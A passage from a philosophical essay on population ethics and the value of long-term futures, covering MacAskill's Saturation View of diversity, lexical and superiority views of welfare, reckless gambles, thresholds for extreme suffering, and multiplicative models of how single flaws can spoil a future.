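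Livermore tests the sceptic's explanation more carefully. In his case, a society sends ships to other stars, each carrying frozen embryos that will grow into a permanent colony of about a million people. Under the Identical Plan, every ship carries the same million genomes, which makes the ships easier to produce, so there are more colonies and more wellbeing in total. Under the Unique Plan, there are fewer colonies, each with a different founding population. Livermore stipulates that the larger number of colonies more than makes up for the greater risk that they will all fail in the same way, and that the colonists don't mind having near-copies elsewhere. If the Unique Plan still seems better in some respect, the reason can't be that diversity is useful.

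The case shows that usefulness doesn't justify the preference for diversity, though usefulness might still have caused it. People who have learned that planting only one variety of potato is dangerous may still feel uneasy about copies, even when a thought experiment stipulates that the copies pose no such danger.

The sceptic's other explanation is that variety is a hedge. We don't know what is valuable, so we should make many things in the hope that some of them are. MacAskill again grants that hedging is sometimes sensible but reports that his preference remains. He could add that the case for hedging depends on one's attitude to risk. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that only lives of type A have value and a 50 per cent chance that only lives of type B do, and that each valuable life adds 1. A thousand lives of type A have an expected value of 500, and so do five hundred lives of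 each type. The mixture guarantees some value but is no better on average, so someone who simply maximises expected value on a linear view has no reason here to hedge. Most people are averse to risk, however, so hedging could still explain why they like Variety.

Mosquera (2015) argues in *The harm they inflict when values conflict* that diversity is a relation between things rather than an intrinsic good. Baum and Owe reply that diversity belongs to a group in the way that height belongs to a person. A frog alone is not diverse, but a frog and a human together are. Mosquera also points out that promoting diversity can cause great suffering, for example when conservationists reintroduce predators. That is a good reason not to let diversity override everything else, but diversity could still be good in itself.

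### How the Saturation View works

MacAskill's theory replaces the count of types with a landscape in which each point is a possible type of life or experience. (The theory can use either as its basic unit, though MacAskill prefers experiences.) An experience's type might include its emotional tone, its complexity and what it is about, but not how good it is for the person who has it. A metric d gives the distance between types, with similar types close together, and a measure μ gives the size of each region.

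An experience lights up its own point in the landscape and the points around it, up to a distance called its reach. The total light falling on a point s is the intensity there:

I(s) = Σ f(uᵢ) · κ(d(tᵢ, s) / R(uᵢ))

The sum covers every experience with positive welfare. The type of the i-th experience is tᵢ, and its welfare is uᵢ. The function f turns welfare into intensity, and by default the two are equal. R is the reach, which may be greater for better experiences. The function κ describes how the light fades, from 1 at the experience's own type to 0 at the edge of its reach.

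Intensity can grow without limit, but brightness can't. A saturation function φ converts the first into the second. It rises from 0 towards 1, and it is concave, so each further unit of intensity adds less brightness than the one before. Suffering has its own intensity and brightness, worked out in the same way. The value of a world is then

V = ∫ C(s) · φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) · φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

where I⁺ and I⁻ are the intensities of good and bad experiences, and C(s) is the most value available at point s. The total of C over the whole landscape is finite, which puts an upper limit on value.

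For example, suppose φ(x) = 1 − e^(−x), C is 1 everywhere, and there are a thousand lives, each with welfare 1. Each life lights a patch of size 1 evenly. Lives of the same type light the same patch, and distant lives light patches that don't overlap.

| Arrangement of the 1,000 lives | Intensity in each lit patch | Value |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1,000 | 1 − e^(−1,000) ≈ 1 |
| Ten distant groups of 100 | 100 | 10 × (1 − e^(−100)) ≈ 10 |
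| All distant from one another | 1 | 1,000 × (1 − e^(−1)) ≈ 632 |

Total welfare is 1,000 in every row. Adding more copies to the first row, or making the copies happier, achieves almost nothing, because the patch can never be worth more than 1.

In this example, many barely good lives can also outweigh excellent ones. A life with welfare 0.01 is worth about 0.00995 if it has a patch to itself, so 101 such lives, all very different, are worth slightly more than 1, and therefore more than any number of identical lives, however excellent. To limit this, MacAskill allows the value of better lives to spread further across the landscape, and he requires that worlds containing only barely good lives can never be as valuable as the best worlds without such lives. Perhaps the value of barely good types doesn't spread far, or perhaps these types fill only a small region of the landscape. He thinks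 this is plausible for experiences, since there may be no barely pleasant version of a creative insight or of awe at the sublime. It is less plausible for whole lives, because a life can contain every kind of joy and enough misery to cancel nearly all of it.

### What a measure of distance repairs

On the Saturation View, changing one electron in each sphere makes almost no difference. If we treat the spheres as lives, a thousand lives that differ by an electron light almost exactly the same patch, so they are worth about 1 both before and after the change. The view also has no threshold at which a new type suddenly appears. Suppose types lie along a line and two lives, each with welfare 1, light patches of width w. If the lives are a distance δ ≤ w apart, together they are worth about 0.865 + 0.4 × δ/w. Their value rises smoothly from 0.865 when they are identical to 1.265 when the patches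 no longer overlap.

This satisfies the robustness assumption, with K equal to 0.4/w. But the slope gets steeper as the reach w shrinks, so K is modest only if w isn't tiny. A view with a tiny reach comes close to counting types again.

More dimensions make this worse. Experiences can differ in many respects, so the landscape probably has many dimensions. In a ten-dimensional landscape, the volume within a life's reach is proportional to the tenth power of that reach, so halving the reach divides the volume by 2^10, or 1,024. If a fixed number of lives, scattered widely enough not to overlap, used to cover 60 per cent of the landscape, they would now cover about 0.06 per cent. Doubling every distance in the metric while keeping the reach the same has the same effect.

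If every feasible future had too few lives to fill the landscape, halving the reach would divide the value of each by 1,024, and their relative values wouldn't change. The reach matters more when the best feasible future has more lives than it needs to fill the landscape. That future could still cover nearly all of it after the reach was halved, while the smaller civilisation would fall from mostly great to almost worthless.

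There is no obvious way to determine the reach. Forethought's draft includes a simplified version with nine types in a three-by-three grid, where each good life also lights the neighbouring cells. A monoculture in this grid can light six of the nine cells, or two thirds of the maximum. But MacAskill favours a tiny reach, on which a monoculture is worth almost nothing, because he thinks that coming close to the maximum would intuitively take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience.

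Suppose no experience can light more than a trillion-trillionth (10^(−24)) of the landscape, and count each second of a person's life as a separate experience. An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds. One generation of common-sense utopia, with a hundred billion people, would light at most 0.025 per cent of the landscape. Lighting half would take at least 2,000 generations, even if no second of anyone's life resembled any other. Common-sense utopia would therefore fall far short unless it lasted a very long time and its people became far more varied than humans are now.

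The choice of saturation function is another source of uncertainty. MacAskill prefers one that stays almost linear until there are enormous numbers of near-copies, perhaps trillions of trillions of trillions. Even a function that flattens much sooner than that changes the worked example. With φ(x) = 1 − e^(−x/1,000,000), a thousand lives that are all distant from one another are worth only 0.05 per cent more than a thousand identical ones, instead of 632 times as much. A small society then loses little value through sameness, though a civilisation that fills galaxies with copies still loses a great deal.

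MacAskill leaves open whether the metric can rest on some independent notion of similarity. If it can't, he suggests that we can choose the metric, reach and other settings so that the theory agrees with our considered judgements about which kinds of variety are worth having. This is a respectable way to build a moral theory, but it limits what we can learn from the theory. For example, if we set the reach according to how bad a monoculture seems, we can't then use the theory to find out how bad it is.

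Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* rejects the idea of mapping experience. It argues that people create value by working out in their own lives what is worth caring about, and that nobody can write that knowledge down and compute with it. This seems a better objection to letting a planner use the theory than to the theory itself, since a formula for value could be correct even if nobody could evaluate it.

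Livermore's proposed measure of diversity, adapted from the economist Martin Weitzman, also uses distances. It starts with any member of a collection, adds the member nearest to it, then the one nearest to either of those, and so on. The collection's diversity is the sum of the distances from each added member to the nearest one already included. If neighbouring spheres are a tiny distance ε apart, a thousand of them score only 999ε, which is close to zero.

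However, near-copies can still score highly if there are enough of them. For example, a ten-dimensional cube with sides 0.001 long can hold a grid with 11 points along each side. The grid has 11^10 points, about 26 billion, and each is 0.0001 from its nearest neighbours. These distances add up to about 2.6 million. Two things a full unit apart score just 1, even though they are hundreds of times as different as any two points in the cube. The Saturation View avoids this result if the reach is much larger than the cube, because all 26 billion points would then share nearly the same patch.

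Any such measure also depends on what it compares. In one of Livermore's examples, three people have three experiences each, chosen from X, Y and Z. In Left World, Abe has X, Y and Z, Betty has X, Y and Y, and Caleb has X, Z and Z. In Right World, all three people have X, Y and Z. Each experience occurs three times in both worlds, so the worlds are equally diverse if we compare experiences, but Right World has no diversity if we compare lives.

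Livermore prefers to compare lives, partly because it is hard to say where one experience ends and the next begins. MacAskill leans towards comparing experiences, or similar events within a life, because a theory that compares lives can favour a small benefit to someone with a very unusual life over a larger benefit to someone who is worse off but lives much as others do. Livermore addresses this problem with a case in which there is only enough medicine for a small group with a rare culture or for an equal number of people from a large, uniform one. Valuing diversity favours the small group, but he allows that equal respect may outweigh this. He thinks diversity might outweigh equal respect if the choice were about who comes into existence.

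### Distant copies and repeated suffering

If near-copies add less value, the value a civilisation adds depends on what already exists elsewhere. Suppose our society consists of the thousand scattered lives in the worked example, which add 632 to an otherwise empty universe. If ten near-copies of each life already exist in other galaxies, our thousand lives add only 1,000 × (e^(−10) − e^(−11)), or about 0.03. This is consistent with the robustness assumption, because ten thousand extra lives are a large difference between two universes. But people could then know every detail of their own society without knowing how much value it adds.

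MacAskill points out that the problem arises only where lives overlap. If two populations light separate regions, their values add up, so ancient Egyptians or aliens are relevant to our choices only if their experiences resemble those we could create. With a tiny reach, small populations should rarely overlap, but in an infinite universe overlap may be everywhere. MacAskill concedes that it is hard to see how we could light any region that no other civilisation has lit. In the simplest version of his theory, once a point has infinite intensity, more experiences there add nothing. He leans towards a version that uses infinitely small quantities to break such ties, so that another good life still counts as an improvement.

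Views that value diversity are harder to apply to suffering. MacAskill compares a hell where everyone endures a different torture with one where everyone endures an exact copy of the worst of those tortures. He thinks the varied hell is worse, though he is less confident of this than he is about Variety and Homogeneity. Baum and Owe consider three people in excruciating pain and tentatively think it better for them all to suffer the same kind, but they find the question difficult and don't trust their intuitions about it.

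If suffering saturates in the same way as happiness, the results can be appalling. In the worked example, two very different good lives are worth 1.26, while any number of identical lives of torture, each with welfare −1, are together worth no less than −1. The two good lives therefore outweigh all the torture. MacAskill calls this problem "cheap suffering" and regards the treatment of very bad worlds as the strongest argument against his theory. He can make such cases rare by supposing that suffering saturates only at astronomical numbers, but he can't rule them out.

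Livermore instead lets all suffering count in full, however often it recurs. MacAskill also considers this option, but objects that value would then have an upper limit and no lower one, so even a tiny chance of enough suffering would outweigh a near-certain utopia. Someone might accept that conclusion to avoid saying that the millionth victim of the same torture hardly matters.

### How much weight diversity could have

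Other defenders of diversity say less about its structure and rely more on thought experiments. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, asks what we would hope to find on a planet on the far side of the galaxy that we will never see or affect. He expects readers to prefer life to bare rock, to prefer many different creatures to only microbes, and to hope for intelligent beings who disagree about art and ethics. He says he is inviting readers to notice what they already accept, rather than arguing for it. But most of his comparisons change several things at once. A planet with foxes and bees has minds that a planet of microbes lacks, so we might prefer it even if diversity had no value. The comparison between uniform and diverse opinions changes fewer other things, but we might value disagreement because it shows that people think for themselves.

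Baum and Owe's thought experiments isolate diversity better. In one, the universe is about to end and humanity can save three objects in a capsule that nobody will ever open. Baum and Owe would rather save a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups. These objects might matter as relics of humanity, so Baum and Owe repeat the test with three things called a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, about which we know only that they differ. They still prefer one of each, even if the selection is random. Not everyone will share this preference, least of all those who, like Livermore, think that only the experiences of conscious beings matter.

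Their second experiment concerns a box that makes anything inside it as diverse as possible and changes nothing else. They tentatively favour using it, but find that for large collections the definition of diversity matters a great deal. Given a hundred objects, they would choose 80 to 90 types in unequal numbers rather than a hundred different types, because having exactly one of everything is itself a kind of uniformity. On the simple view that counts types, that choice scores 80 to 90 instead of 100.

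In the last thought experiment, a genie will rearrange the cosmos in whatever way is morally best. The arrangement with the most wellbeing might be a single pattern repeated everywhere. One author would accept this and use diversity only to break ties, while the other would give up a little wellbeing for diversity.

On either view, valuing diversity does little to make value fragile. Suppose that diversity has 5 per cent of the weight in a sum and wellbeing has 95 per cent, with each measured as a share of its own maximum. A monoculture with perfect wellbeing and no diversity is worth at least 0.95 of the best feasible future, which makes it a eutopia. On the Saturation View with a tiny reach, the same monoculture could be worth less than a billionth of the best feasible future, because diversity determines how much each further bit of wellbeing is worth, rather than being a separate good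 added to wellbeing.

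## Lexical views

Lexical views start from the idea that some goods rank so far above others that no amount of the lesser good makes up for losing the greater one. MacAskill has to add a special requirement to the Saturation View to get a similar result, that barely good lives, however many, can never match the best worlds.

People hold these views mainly to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, which follows if the value of a population equals its total welfare. Ten billion wonderful lives, at welfare 100, would then be worth less than two trillion lives at welfare 1, which are barely worth living.

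Someone who can't believe this may decide that barely good lives don't add up in the way that totals do. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, distinguish two relations that could hold between goods:

- A is strongly superior to B if a single A is better than any number of Bs.
- A is weakly superior to B if some number of As is better than any number of Bs.

Weak superiority is enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone can hold that ten billion excellent lives are better than any number of barely good ones, while accepting that enough barely good lives are better than one excellent life. The Archimedean view rejects both weak and strong superiority and holds that enough of a lesser good always outweighs a greater one. Most everyday choices fit this view. For example, someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen will presumably choose Copenhagen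 if the trip there is long enough.

Superiority also seems plausible within a single life. Parfit thought that a century of ecstasy would give him a better life than an eternity in which every day was barely worth living. John Stuart Mill held that people would not give up some pleasures for any quantity of others, if they knew both kinds. *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (Vinding, 2020) cites the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld's view that extreme suffering, if intense and long enough, is worse than any amount of mild suffering. The philosopher Simon Knutsson defines a further relation between bads and goods, on which some amount of a bad is so terrible that no amount of a good can compensate for it.

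These claims are easy to confuse because superiority can affect how pleasures combine into a good life or how good lives combine into a good world. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz observe that someone could consistently think that enough trivial pleasures make a life better for the person living it than a few profound ones do, and also that one life with profound pleasures adds more value to the world than any number of lives without them.

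### Why superiority must appear between neighbours

Suppose we line up kinds of life from excellent to barely good, with each kind only slightly worse than the one before. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the first kind is weakly superior to the last, then some kind in the series is weakly superior to the next one. The proof assumes that betterness is transitive and that it is complete, so that of any two collections of lives, one is at least as good as the other.

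We can start with just three kinds of life, A, B and C, where A is weakly superior to C.

1. By definition, there is some number m such that m lives of kind A are better than any number of kind C.
2. If A is weakly superior to B, we have found a superior neighbour and can stop.
3. If it isn't, then some number k of B lives is large enough that m lives of kind A are not better. By completeness, those k lives of kind B are at least as good as m lives of kind A.
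4. By transitivity, k lives of kind B are better than any number of kind C, so B is weakly superior to C.

For a longer series, we apply the same reasoning to the first kind, the second and the last. Either the first is weakly superior to the second, or the second is weakly superior to the last. If only the latter is true, we drop the first kind and repeat the argument with the shorter series. Unless we find a kind that is weakly superior to the next one sooner, we eventually reach the last two kinds, and the earlier of these is weakly superior to the later.

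The proof works however small the difference between neighbouring welfare levels. Going from welfare 100 to welfare 1 takes 990 steps of a tenth, or 99 million steps of a millionth. Both series must contain a step at which enough lives at one level are better than any number of lives at the next, although nobody living those lives could tell them apart.

Rejecting completeness doesn't help much. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz call A minimally superior to B if there is some number of As that no number of Bs is better than. This allows for cases in which neither collection is better and the two aren't equally good. If the first item in a series is minimally superior to the last, then some item in the series must be minimally superior to the next, and the proof needs only transitivity.

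### How much can depend on the jump

The proof establishes that a jump exists but not how much value depends on it. Consider two orderings that both avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

The threshold ordering compares populations first by the total welfare of everyone at 50 or above, and counts lower lives only to break ties. One life at 50 therefore outranks any number of lives at 49.9. Suppose a million and one people are all at 49.9. If we raise one of them by 0.1 to 50 and lower the other million to 1, those million people lose 48.9 million points of welfare in total. The outcome is still better on this ordering, because the total welfare of people at 50 or above rises from 0 to 50.

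This is a clear case of hypersensitivity. The superiority arises entirely at a single point on the scale. Lives above that point trade off against each other in the ordinary way, so two lives at 50.1 are better than one at 100. If experiences were ordered similarly, and the society that bans one kind of experience had banned the only kind above the threshold, any society with even one such experience would outrank it.

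In the bounded ordering, n lives of a slightly better kind are worth 100(1 − 2^(−n)), and n lives of a slightly worse kind are worth 99(1 − 2^(−n)). Each further life of the same kind adds half as much as the one before.

| Number of lives | Value if all are of the better kind | Value if all are of the worse kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 2 | 75 | 74.25 |
| 6 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| 7 | 99.2 | 98.2 |
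| No limit | Approaches 100 | Approaches 99 |

Seven lives of the better kind are worth 99.2, and no number of lives of the worse kind is worth more than 99. The better kind is therefore weakly superior. But the difference in value is small. A single life of the worse kind is worth nearly as much as one of the better kind, and a trillion lives of the worse kind are worth 99 per cent as much as a trillion of the better kind. Superiority means only that one collection ranks above another, and the difference in value between them can be as small as we like.

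Small differences of this sort can add up to strong superiority. Suppose we extend the series so that each kind of life has an upper limit 1 per cent lower than that of the kind before, and one life is always worth half its kind's limit. No kind is strongly superior to the next, because two lives of the next kind are always better than one life of the kind before. But after 69 steps the limit has fallen to 49.98, so a single life of the first kind, worth 50, is better than any number of lives of the seventieth kind.

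Unlike the bounded ordering, the threshold ordering satisfies independence, the principle that replacing part of a collection with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. In the bounded ordering, two lives of the worse kind are better than one of the better kind. If independence held, swapping each of seven lives of the better kind for two of the worse kind would give a result at least as good. But the resulting fourteen lives are worth 98.99, which is less than the 99.2 of the original seven.

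Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that, given independence, anything weakly superior is also strongly superior, and strong superiority between the ends of a series implies strong superiority between some pair of neighbours. A defender of superiority can therefore either accept an abrupt break, as in the threshold ordering, or reject independence and say that how much a life adds depends on what else exists.

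In the bounded ordering, every life has a finite value, but a large enough group of better lives still outranks any number of worse ones. Some writers overlook this option. Jonathan Riley, in his work on Mill, argues that a higher pleasure must either be worth some finite quantity of lower pleasure or be infinitely more valuable. This would be right if values simply added up, but in the bounded ordering they do not.

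It is therefore unclear how much the proof should worry anyone. In an earlier paper, *Millian Superiorities*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz say they can't agree on what to conclude from it. One option is to give up superiority altogether, and another is to stop thinking of weak superiority as a drastic difference. The difference plainly isn't drastic in the bounded ordering, but it is as drastic as it could be in the threshold ordering.

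### Gambling for the higher good

A ranking alone doesn't tell us how large a gap in value is. Even an ordering with strong superiority can usually be represented by ordinary finite numbers. For example, we could give every population without a life at 50 or above a number between 0 and 1, and every population with at least one such life a number above 1, but those numbers would show only the order. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, the numbers also measure the size of gaps because they come from comparisons with gambles, and lexical views can imply very strange verdicts about gambles.

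The most natural way to extend the threshold ordering to gambles is to compare the expected total welfare of lives at 50 or above, and to use lives below 50 only to break ties. A one-in-a-billion chance of a single life at 50, with nothing otherwise, has an expected total from lives at 50 or above of 0.00000005. For a guarantee of a hundred billion lives at 49.9, that total is 0, so the gamble is better. In general, any chance of gaining the higher good outweighs any certain amount of the lower good.

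Lexical views violate continuity, the condition that some gamble between the best and worst of three outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) distinguishes two types of violation. A reckless person takes any gamble on the best outcome, however poor the odds, while a stubborn person refuses every such gamble, however good the odds.

The threshold ordering requires both recklessness, as in the case just described, and stubbornness. For example, one life at 50 might already be guaranteed, and we could add a hundred billion lives at 49.9 by accepting a one-in-a-trillion risk that nobody exists at all. The risk slightly lowers the expected higher total, so the ordering ranks refusing above accepting.

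Treating the higher good as infinitely valuable would be worse than a lexical view, on which a greater chance of the higher good is at least better than a smaller one. As Arrhenius and Rabinowicz note, every nonzero chance of an infinitely valuable good has the same infinite expected value, so a one-in-a-billion chance would be as good as a near certainty.

In *Value and unacceptable risk* (2005), Arrhenius and Rabinowicz discuss Larry Temkin's series of outcomes, in which each outcome is slightly worse than the one before and the last is much worse than the first. They suspect that continuity fails even in cases where it looks harmless. For example, the threshold ordering implies that a one-in-a-billion chance of a life at 50, with nothing otherwise, is better than a guaranteed life at 49.9, although few people would hesitate to prefer the guaranteed life.

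Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only views that satisfy continuity and the other conditions of expected utility theory, so their survey of fussy and easygoing views leaves out orderings like this one. Such an ordering can't give every future a value on their scale. Suppose everyone in common-sense utopia is at 49.9 and the best feasible future has many lives above 50. Common-sense utopia is better than extinction, so its value should be above 0. But any chance of the best feasible future, however small, is better still, so the value of common-sense utopia should also be below every positive number, and no ordinary number meets both conditions.

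That doesn't settle how hard it is to reach a great future on a lexical view. If the threshold were low enough, nearly everyone in a rich society might pass it. But in the threshold ordering, the total welfare of lives above the threshold grows in proportion to the resources used, just as on a linear view. The argument that linear views are fussy therefore applies here too, restricted to lives that pass the threshold.

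One of the strongest lexical views about suffering is that a single hour of torture outweighs any amount of good. On that view, common-sense utopia would be worse than an extinction without torture if even one of its hundred billion people were tortured for an hour.

None of this applies to the bounded ordering if we use its values to calculate expected value, so weak superiority does not by itself make anyone reckless. Suppose we can have ten lives of the worse kind for certain, worth 98.9, or take a gamble that yields seven lives of the better kind if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The gamble is better only if its chance of success is above 99.7 per cent.

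An argument from Barrington helps explain why the bounded ordering escapes. In it, a safe planet is certain to hold 11 billion mediocre lives, while a longshot planet has a tiny chance of holding 11 billion great lives and is otherwise empty. Given continuity, the safe planet is better if the chance is small enough, say, one in a million.

If value is separable, the safe planet remains better whatever other planets contain. So seven million safe planets are better than seven million longshots. But the chance that at least one longshot succeeds is about 99.9 per cent. By continuity, a high enough chance of 11 billion great lives is better than a certainty of 10 billion, and if 99.9 per cent isn't high enough, we can add more planets. By transitivity, a vast number of mediocre lives is better than 10 billion great ones, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

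The threshold ordering blocks the argument at the first step, because even a one-in-a-million chance of great lives is better than the safe planet. The bounded ordering blocks it by violating separability. The first life of the better kind adds 50 and the eighth only 0.4, so the value a new life adds depends on how many similar lives there are, as it does on the Saturation View.

### What happens if we ignore small chances

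An obvious remedy for recklessness is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Petra Kosonen suggests this in reply to an argument by Jacob Nebel, which Barrington also discusses.

Nebel's argument starts from the plausible thought that a guaranteed mediocre life is better for you than a tiny chance of a great life and otherwise never existing. Suppose ten quadrillion possible people face this choice. In the lottery, ten billion of them get great lives and the rest never exist, so each has a one-in-a-million chance. If the guarantee is better for everyone, it seems better overall. Ten quadrillion mediocre lives would then seem better than ten billion great ones, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

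A believer in superiority could insist that even the tiniest chance of a great life is better for each person than the guarantee. Nebel calls this attitude "absurdly reckless". Kosonen's alternative is to ignore each person's chance because it is so small. The guarantee is then better for each person, but the lottery can still be better overall, because somebody is certain to get a great life.

Barrington shows that this combination leads to something much worse than the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose that great lives start at welfare 80, that heaven is a life at 100 and hell a life at −100, and that we ignore any possibility with a probability below one in a million. Prospects A and Z lead to the following lives:

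| Possibility | Probability | Life under A | Life under Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million separate possibilities | Each just under one in a million, 99.9% in total | −100 | 100 |
| One further possibility | One in a million | 80 | Just under 80 |
| Everything else | About 0.1% | −100 | Just under 80 |

Z will almost certainly lead to heaven, and A to hell. But we ignore the million possibilities in the top row, since each falls below the cut-off. Among the remaining possibilities, only A offers any chance of a great life, and superiority makes that chance decisive, so A counts as better. The same reasoning works for any number of people, provided that A's lucky outcome has enough great lives to outrank any number of lesser ones. Barrington calls this result the Preposterous Conclusion.

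Both parts of the combination contribute to the absurdity. Ignoring small chances removes the near certainty of heaven under Z and of hell under A. Superiority then makes it irrelevant that, in the bottom row, A leads to hell and Z to an almost great life.

A defender could add that avoiding horrible lives is also superior to lesser goods. Barrington replies that we can move A's bad lives to just above the horrible range, which leaves a slightly milder version of the problem. Grouping the million possibilities into one would help the defender, since together they are far too probable to ignore. But Barrington gives each a slightly different outcome, so there is no obvious reason to group them.

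The more promising repair is to apply the cut-off to a prospect's total chance of producing a great life. Z's chance is 99.9 per cent, so it would count, and Z would be better. Barrington mentions this idea but doubts that anyone has worked it out. The repair would still give odd results near the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is one in a million. A offers exactly that chance of a great life and nothing otherwise, while Z offers a very slightly smaller chance and guarantees an almost great life if it fails. We would count A's chance and ignore Z's, so A would be better, even though Z is almost as likely to produce a great life and is much better than A if it doesn't.

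### Thresholds for extreme suffering

Vinding defends lexical views about suffering against an argument based on a series of experiences of heat. The first is a day of burning at 500 degrees Celsius, the second is 10 days at 490 degrees, the third is 100 days at 480 degrees, and so on, down to 10^45 days at 50 degrees. If each experience is worse than the one before, then a very long time at an uncomfortable temperature is worse than a day of burning.

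Vinding (2020) points out in *Clarifying lexical thresholds* that temperature is a poor guide to experience. A person kept at 50 degrees for long enough would go from discomfort to agony. Someone with a lexical view can agree that this is worse than a day at 500 degrees. They only have to hold that no number of separate moments of mild discomfort could be worse than that day.

Vinding therefore bases the threshold on the sufferer's state of mind. On the view he describes, suffering is unbearable if it is too intense for the sufferer to consent to, and one instance of unbearable suffering is worse than any amount of mild, bearable suffering. The boundary depends on the person and on how long the pain lasts, so no particular temperature marks it. A pain of constant intensity might be bearable for an hour and then become unbearable. Vinding adds that bearability probably comes in degrees, and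 that the extremes can differ clearly even if the boundary between them is fuzzy.

This is a good answer to the argument about heat, but we can instead build a series of experiences, arranged in tiny steps from completely unbearable to perfectly bearable. The proof about neighbours then applies, as long as every comparison has an answer. Fuzziness may mean that some comparisons have no answer, but the weaker result about minimal superiority needs only transitivity. Vinding can reasonably say that the boundary depends on many things and is hard to find, but it is harder to see how he could avoid an important difference between some pair of very similar experiences.

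In the essay on abrupt breaks, Vinding argues that the difference can at least be mild. Suppose that three seconds of torment are worse than any number of seconds of pain from a stubbed toe, but one second of torment is not. We can then go from one second of toe pain to one, two and finally three seconds of torment. At each step, enough of the lesser bad is worse than one instance of the greater, yet no amount of toe pain is worse than three seconds of torment. Strong superiority therefore holds between the ends of the sequence but not between any neighbours, as with the bounded ordering.

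This view again gives up independence. If a million seconds of toe pain are worse than one second of torment, it seems that three million seconds of toe pain should be worse than three seconds of torment. Vinding mentions versions on which the three seconds must happen to the same person, perhaps without a break. These have a natural explanation, since pain can become unbearable by continuing. He also mentions versions on which it doesn't matter who suffers. These are harder to believe, because three strangers in different galaxies could each suffer for one second without making one another's pain less bearable.

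Vinding thinks critics too often treat the Archimedean view as the default. To add up mild discomforts until they outweigh a day of extreme suffering, we have to assume that both kinds of badness fit on one numerical scale, and that the scale is the same for different people. Many philosophers reject these assumptions. This is a fair reason to ask critics for an argument, but it gives lexical views little support.

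Another common objection is that lexical intuitions come from scope neglect, our tendency to give too little weight to the number of individuals affected. Nobody can picture 10^45 mild headaches, so perhaps we shouldn't trust our sense that they matter less than one day of torture. Vinding (2022) replies that we are also bad at imagining intensity. People who feel fine can't grasp how terrible extreme suffering is, and some torture survivors say that no one who has been spared it can comprehend it. He adds that studies of scope neglect typically ask how much people will donate to help larger or smaller groups with the same problem. They don't test whether many small harms can outweigh one very different harm.

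These points weaken the objection, since we have no obvious way to tell which bias is stronger. But if we fail to grasp how intense suffering can be, that doesn't support a lexical view in particular. If we underestimate torture by a factor of a million, we should count it a million times more heavily, and enough headaches could still outweigh it.

To support a lexical view, Vinding also needs to claim that mild discomfort and extreme suffering are bad in different ways. He compares this difference to the one between ugly art and extreme suffering. Someone might think that ugly art is bad in itself and still deny that any amount of it could be as bad as torture. It would be strange to blame this judgement on trouble with large numbers, so a lexical judgement needn't be a mistake of that kind. It is less clear that the comparison carries over to two kinds of suffering, because a gradual series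 of experiences connects a mild headache to agony, and nothing similar seems to connect an ugly painting to agony.

Vinding also distinguishes thought experiments, where we can stipulate that every headache is mild, from real decisions, where some people who seem mildly uncomfortable may be in agony. If this is true of one in a billion, then two billion apparently mild cases contain two cases of extreme suffering in expectation, compared with one if a single person is clearly being tortured. Someone with a lexical view should then help the two billion, just as an Archimedean might, but their reason would be the two expected cases of agony. The mild discomfort of everyone else would matter only as a tie-breaker.

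## Products, upper limits and single flaws

Extreme suffering is one of many flaws that might spoil an otherwise good future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such flaws are common and easy to miss. Since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals with great cruelty, and often this wasn't obviously wrong even to the victims. Today, the suffering of farmed animals may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

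Wealth and freedom might remove these flaws, but others could survive even if everyone got most of what they wanted. For example, a society could have the wrong number of people. By total welfare, two trillion lives at welfare 1 are better than ten billion at welfare 100. On critical-level views, each life contributes its welfare minus some positive level. If that level is 5, the smaller population is worth 950 billion and the larger one minus 8 trillion.

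A society could also go wrong in how it treats digital minds. If people own them as they now own software, these minds might be far worse off than they could have been. If they get full voting rights, they may multiply faster than humans and soon outvote them, which would be a disaster if human values are distinctively important. Mistakes about wellbeing could be just as serious. Machines in constant bliss, with no friends or knowledge, are close to ideal if only experience matters, but close to worthless if a good life also needs friendship and understanding.

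The allocation of space raises similar problems. If the first settlers keep whatever they reach, a few people may control most of the galaxies forever. If everyone gets an equal share and can't easily trade it, many galaxies will go to people who waste them. Some environmentalists would rather leave nearly all of space untouched, which on other views would lose most of the future's potential value.

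Moorhouse and MacAskill list thirteen kinds of mistake, including these four, discounting the future too heavily, and locking in values before anyone has thought hard about them. For many of these mistakes, there is no safe option acceptable on every reasonable moral view.

### Multiplying the factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that one flaw could remove most of a future's value because that value may be the product of several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. In their example, a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average score is 0.78, but the product is 0.021, because the third factor alone removes 97 per cent of the value.

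The toy model has five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, but the expected product is 0.5^5, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures have a product below 0.034, and only one in a thousand exceeds 0.48. Moorhouse and MacAskill use 0.48 as the best feasible value in this example, although their definition refers to the 99.99th percentile, which is about 0.64.

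With 0.64 as the benchmark, a mostly-great future needs a product above 0.32, and only about 0.6 per cent of futures have one. A future with equal scores on all five factors needs about 0.8 on each. Perfect scores on four factors are not enough if the fifth is below 0.32. The median future has a product of about 0.009, or 1.5 per cent of the best feasible value.

In the EA Forum's *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one need not be barren. It could still be far better than the world today, and its people's joy and freedom would be real.

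### Changing the assumptions

The share of futures that are mostly great falls quickly as the number of factors rises. It is 50 per cent with one factor, 16 per cent with two, 4 per cent with three, 1.5 per cent with four and 0.08 per cent with ten. The share falls below 1 per cent, the threshold Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest for a fussy view, only with five or more factors.

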